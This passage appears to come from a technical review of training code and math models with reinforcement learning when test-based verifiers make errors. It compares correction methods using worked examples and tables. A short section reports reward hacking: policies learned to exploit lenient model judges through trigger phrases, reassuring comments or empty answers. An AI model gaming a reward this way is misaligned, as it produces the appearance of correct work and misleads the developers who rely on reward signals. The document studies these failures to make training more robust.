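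They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without TinyV. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

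Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to verify. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. These averages may understate the benefit, because the researchers graded those three benchmarks with the rule-based verifier, which can reject correct answers in unusual formats. But they also chose training questions on which the rules had rejected correct answers, so TinyV would have fewer wrong rejections to fix in an ordinary dataset.

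TinyV lengthened each training step by only 6%. Gupta and Joshi describe another system that checks answers first with rules and then with a model. That system gained 2.3 points but lengthened training time by 25.7%. They also cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

All these results are from mathematics, and Xu and colleagues leave software engineering to future work. Rechecking code is harder because the verifier has to decide whether a whole program meets its specification, while TinyV compares two short expressions. TinyV also treats the answer key as correct, so it could not recognize a right answer when the key is wrong. A code verifier that relied on the reference solution would fail on the leap-year task for the same reason.

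When errors are random, rerunning the test suite can serve as a second verifier. If an overloaded machine causes 5% of correct programs to fail at random, rerunning every failure once reduces the FNR to 0.25%.

### What a second verifier adds and risks

Suppose the earlier policy writes 1,000 programs, 400 of them correct, and the verifier has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 0. The verifier rejects 80 correct programs and all 600 wrong ones. If a second verifier then accepts 80% of the rejected correct programs and 3% of the wrong ones, 64 more correct programs and 18 wrong ones receive a reward. The FNR falls to 4%, the FPR rises to 3%, and J rises from 0.80 to 0.93.

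A higher J does not always mean faster learning. The speed formulas from the theory section give these speeds relative to error-free training:

| Accuracy on the problem | Very large groups: tests alone | Very large groups: with second verifier | Groups of 8: tests alone | Groups of 8: with second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 91% |
| 50% | 82% | 93% | 81% | 93% |
| 90% | 53% | 82% | 68% | 90% |

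When 10% of the policy's programs are correct, the second verifier restores 16 correct programs in every 1,000 but also accepts 27 wrong ones. This slightly slows learning in very large groups. In groups of eight, the second verifier still helps because fewer groups end up with no reward. The benefit is largest when the policy is strong.

These figures assume that the new false positives are random. But suppose the second verifier accepts any program with a comment claiming that it handles every edge case, and 3% of wrong programs happen to include one. GRPO then reinforces the comment, because it earns the reward whether or not the program works. As the policy writes it more often, the FPR climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero. By contrast, a program must still be correct to pass a strict format test.

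Policies have found such triggers in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. Those judges scored every answer, but limiting a judge to rejected answers would not prevent this. The tests reject most wrong programs, so the judge would still see them. TinyV is somewhat protected because it sees only a short final answer. A program's comments and variable names give a policy more room to influence a judge. Gupta and Joshi also point out that Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's FPR.

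### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can use arithmetic to offset them on average, without rechecking each program. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both assume that the verifier errs at random with a fixed FNR and FPR.

The backward correction changes the reward:

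corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

Suppose the FNR is 20% and the FPR is 10%, so J is 0.7. An accepted program gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct program passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong program passes 10% of the time and averages 0. These averages equal the rewards an error-free verifier would give, although a single program may still get the wrong reward.

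The forward correction needs only the FNR. It weights accepted programs by the FNR and rejected programs by −(1 − FNR), here +0.2 and −0.8. A correct program then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Adding the same constant to every program's weight does not change the average update, so the weights affect it only through the gap between correct and wrong programs. That gap is J, so the update points in the right direction but is smaller than with error-free tests.

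The two methods differ most when the verifier is poor. With an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 40%, J is only 0.1. The backward correction gives rewards of +6 and −4, so a few wrong verdicts can dominate a batch, while the forward weights are +0.5 and −0.5. Cai and colleagues found that the forward method learned faster and stayed stable at higher error rates.

Uncorrected rewards also have a gap of J. In the simplest form of policy training, the forward weights and the uncorrected rewards therefore produce the same average update on a single problem and differ only in the random variation around it. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO's normalisation, so this equivalence may not hold exactly in their experiments.

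### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues adapt the backward correction to GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In GRPO, correcting the rewards has no effect on its own. The correction subtracts a constant and divides by J, but GRPO then subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels both changes. So the researchers also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under error-free rewards.

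Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, the FNR is 20% and the FPR is 0. Accepted programs get a corrected reward of 1.25 and rejected ones get 0, so the variance is 0.375. Random rejections of correct programs account for 0.125 of this. The remaining 0.25 is the variance that error-free tests would produce.

The variance estimate is unreliable in small groups. If all eight programs in a group are correct and the tests reject one, the estimated variance is −0.08. The method replaces negative estimates with a small positive number. If that number is 0.01, the rejected program's advantage is −10.9, compared with −2.65 in ordinary GRPO, so the correction makes the mistaken penalty about four times as large.

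For Dr. GRPO, the correction divides every advantage by J. Because El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. Theory predicts a lower end point when false negatives and a KL penalty occur together, and a weaker penalty can offset this. But a developer could get the same effect by retuning those two settings, without estimating any error rates, so an uncorrected run with retuned settings would be a useful control.

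These are some of the results with Dr. GRPO. GSM8K is a set of mathematics problems, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

| Task and source of errors | Model | FPR, FNR | Uncorrected | Corrected | Error-free rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, injected at random | Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| MATH, injected at random | Qwen3-4B | 10%, 20% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 52.2% |
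| MATH, injected at random | Llama-3.2-3B | 10%, 20% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K, learned reward model | Llama-3.2-1B | 2%, 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% | |
| APPS, learned reward model | Qwen3-0.6B | 53%, 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% | |
| APPS, learned reward model | Llama-3.2-1B | 53%, 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% | |

The corrected run did better in all 16 of the Dr. GRPO comparisons with injected errors, so the benefit is probably real in this setup, but its size is less certain. In the first row, the corrected run beat the run with error-free rewards by 5 points. More accurate rewards can't explain this gap, because corrected rewards match error-free ones only on average.

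Two of the GRPO runs, which used the same reward model, suggest how much results vary by chance. One used uncorrected rewards and scored 76.5%. The other corrected only the rewards, which should make no difference, and scored 72.8%. The full correction scored 79.1%, but its 2.6-point gain over the uncorrected run is smaller than the 3.7-point gap between the first two runs.

The APPS results are the only ones on code, and they don't involve faulty tests. A language model scored each program without running it, and it marked more than half of the wrong programs as correct.

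### Estimating the rates

The corrections depend on accurate estimates of the error rates. To measure these rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems. They left half of the reference answers unchanged and corrupted the other half by changing numbers in math answers and adding bugs to code, then counted how often the reward model misclassified each kind. On GSM8K this gave about 1,500 examples, enough to estimate J to within roughly 18–24% of its true value with 95% confidence.

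This procedure would not work for most test suites. Most reference solutions have already passed their tests, so the estimated false negative rate would be close to zero even if the tests rejected every other correct program.

Cai and colleagues instead estimate the FNR during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. In the 1,000-program example, the tests accept 320 programs and reject 680, so the second verifier would recheck 68. With the accuracy assumed earlier, it would mark about 8.2 of those correct on average, which scales to about 82 of all 680 rejections. The estimated FNR is then 82 / (320 + 82), or 20.4%, close to the true 20%.

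The estimate is worse for a weak policy. If only 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct, the tests accept 80 and reject 920. The second verifier would count 43 of the rejected programs as correct, though 27 of them are wrong. The estimated FNR would be 35%, although the true rate is still 20%.

The results Gupta and Joshi report all come from mathematics. When the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

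### One average rate, many different problems

A single false-negative rate for a whole dataset can be wrong for most of its parts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the audit of four mathematics verifiers mentioned earlier, gives separate rates for different kinds of answer. One verifier rejected 37% of the correct answers whose spacing or punctuation had changed, but almost none of those with square roots. Another rejected 4% of the reformatted answers and 35% of those with square roots.

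Suppose a verifier has a false negative rate of 40% on half of the problems and 0 on the rest. The average is 20%, so the backward correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every update by 1.25. Updates are then 25% too large on the problems without false negatives and still 25% too small on the others.

Wrong expected answers are an extreme case. The theory section's set of 100 problems, 20 of them with wrong expected answers, also has an average FNR of 20%. The backward correction enlarges the updates on the 80 sound problems, which don't need it. On the other 20, every reward in a group is zero, so there is no update to enlarge.

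Correction can also reinforce a mistake. In the leap-year group, the test rejects five correct programs and accepts one that repeats the reference solution's error. With an assumed FNR of 20%, the backward correction raises the incorrect program's reward from 1 to 1.25. The forward correction gives the incorrect program a weight of +0.2 and each of the five correct programs a weight of −0.8.

The backward correction could fix this group's rewards if it used the group's own error rates. The FNR is 100%, the FPR is one-third and J is −1/3, so the accepted program would get −2 and the rejected ones +1. But a developer who knows that a test rejects every correct program can repair or remove the test. If the test also rejects every wrong program, J is zero and the correction is undefined.

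Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on problem-level errors and supplied it with the true error rates. In their mathematics tests, half of the problems had wrong answer keys. The forward correction and four other modified algorithms all scored 3.1 to 7.3% lower than training on clean data did, and none beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark.

When the test was repeated on the Text2SQL problems with wrong reference queries, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected data. The shortfall with ordinary GRPO was 5.7 to 12.1%, so the correction brought no consistent improvement. This is the most direct evidence that such a correction does not compensate for faulty references in code.

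### Partial credit

Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and the leap-year task has ten tests, one of them wrong. Five correct programs pass nine tests, the program with the leap-year mistake passes all ten, and the two other wrong programs pass four each. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Programs | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct | −0.38 | +0.50 |
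| 1 with the leap-year mistake | +2.65 | +0.94 |
| 2 wrong for other reasons | −0.38 | −1.71 |

Programs with the leap-year mistake still have the highest advantage, but training now makes the correct programs more likely instead of less. Partial credit can limit the harm from a wrong expected answer even when no one knows which answer is wrong.

Partial credit protects much less against a faulty test when every program is correct. If seven programs score 1 and the faulty test reduces the eighth to 0.9, GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation. The eighth program's advantage is then −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so partial credit makes its penalty ten times smaller.

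Partial credit also rewards programs that are nearly right. A program that fails only on empty input may pass nine of ten tests and score the same as a correct program that one faulty test rejects. This weakens the training signal for handling the edge case. Some faults, such as a test file that imports a function not named in the task, can make a correct program fail every test.

Plesner and colleagues gave partial credit in their MBPP experiments, and the policies tolerated many random errors. They did not include an all-or-nothing version for comparison, so it is unknown how much partial credit contributed to this tolerance.

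In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) combine a 0-or-1 verifier with continuous scores from a reward model, partly because 0-or-1 verifiers give too little credit to alternative answers. A correct program can then earn some reward even if it fails every test, but the method also exposes the policy to the reward model's errors.

### Ignoring failures or penalising them less

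Another option is to learn only from accepted rollouts. The update would then ignore the correct program that printed `A C D` in the shortest-path group, rather than penalise it. But that program would still become less likely, because raising the probability of the accepted programs leaves less for all the others.

Ignoring failures means giving accepted programs a weight of 1 and rejected programs a weight of 0. Learning only from failures means weights of 0 and −1. The two schemes differ by a constant, so over many fresh rollouts they move the policy in the same direction. Within a single batch, however, ignoring failures prevents a large penalty on a correct program that the tests rejected. The drawback is that a group in which every program passes still produces an update, which reinforces whichever programs the policy sampled.

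One compromise is to halve the penalties for rejected programs. Whether this helps depends on how many of those programs are correct. With a false negative rate of 20%, about 95% of rejected programs are correct on a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time, so halving the penalties mostly reduces undeserved ones. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, only about 2% of rejected programs are correct, so halving mostly reduces the penalties on wrong programs.

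Smaller penalties also slow learning. In a large group with pass rate q, halving the penalties multiplies the average update by 1 − q/2. In the example with 99% accuracy, this reduces the update to 60% of its size, in addition to the slowdown that false negatives already cause. At 10% accuracy, the update keeps 96% of its size.

The closest experiment is Zhu and Kang's test of DAPO, which lets a token's probability rise by more than it can fall in one update. DAPO did not help with wrong answer keys in mathematics, but it also differs from GRPO in other ways.

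### Trusting only the rejections

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, NOPO, is for tasks with weak tests, such as the few public examples in a contest problem. Many wrong programs pass these tests, so NOPO only penalises failures and gives no direct reward for passing.

To limit the penalties, NOPO makes each one fade once the program is less likely than under the reference model. It also multiplies the penalties by the share of the group that passed, so a group with no passing programs has no effect.

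On CodeContests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with NOPO solved 50.5% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 43.8% for GRPO. On the first attempt it solved 26.9%, compared with 37.2% for GRPO. NOPO kept the model's programs more varied than GRPO did, but each attempt was less likely to succeed.

The method depends on rejected programs being wrong. The paper assumes that every correct program passes the public tests, so it sets the share of rejected programs that are wrong at 100% without measuring it. Public tests probably cause fewer false negatives than a large hidden suite, because there are few of them and the policy can see the expected format. But if a problem has several shortest paths and a public test stores only one as the expected output, the test still rejects correct programs that return another.

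Weighting by the pass rate makes such mistakes worse for a strong policy. If a group consists of eight correct programs and the test rejects one, NOPO gives the rejected program seven-eighths of the full penalty. It therefore penalises failures most heavily on problems where they are most likely to be false negatives.

The table compares the methods by type of error. "Untested" means none of the studies above tested the method against false negatives of that type.

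| Method | Random error | Problem-level error | Output-dependent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second verifier for rejected rollouts | Untested; rerunning the tests should help | Untested; should fail if it relies on the same wrong answer | Mathematics only: average gain of 2.6–2.8 points |
| Backward correction | Mathematics only: gains of 0.5–15.5 points | Untested; should fail without each problem's own rates | Mathematics: gains of 2.3–6.7 points. Code, with a learned reward model instead of tests: 0.1–1.5 points |
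| Forward correction | Mathematics only: better than no correction | Code (Text2SQL) and mathematics: no consistent gain | Mathematics only: 31.2, compared with 20.4 uncorrected |
| Partial credit | Used on code, but its effect is unknown | Untested; should help if only a few tests are wrong | Untested; should help unless nearly every program is correct |
| Accepted rollouts only | Untested | Untested; still rewards a match with a wrong answer | Untested; still favours the accepted style |
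| Smaller penalties for rejection | Untested | Untested; still rewards a match with a wrong answer | Untested; still favours the accepted style |
| Negative-only updates | Untested; should do harm near mastery | Untested; should penalise correct programs | Untested; should penalise the rejected style |
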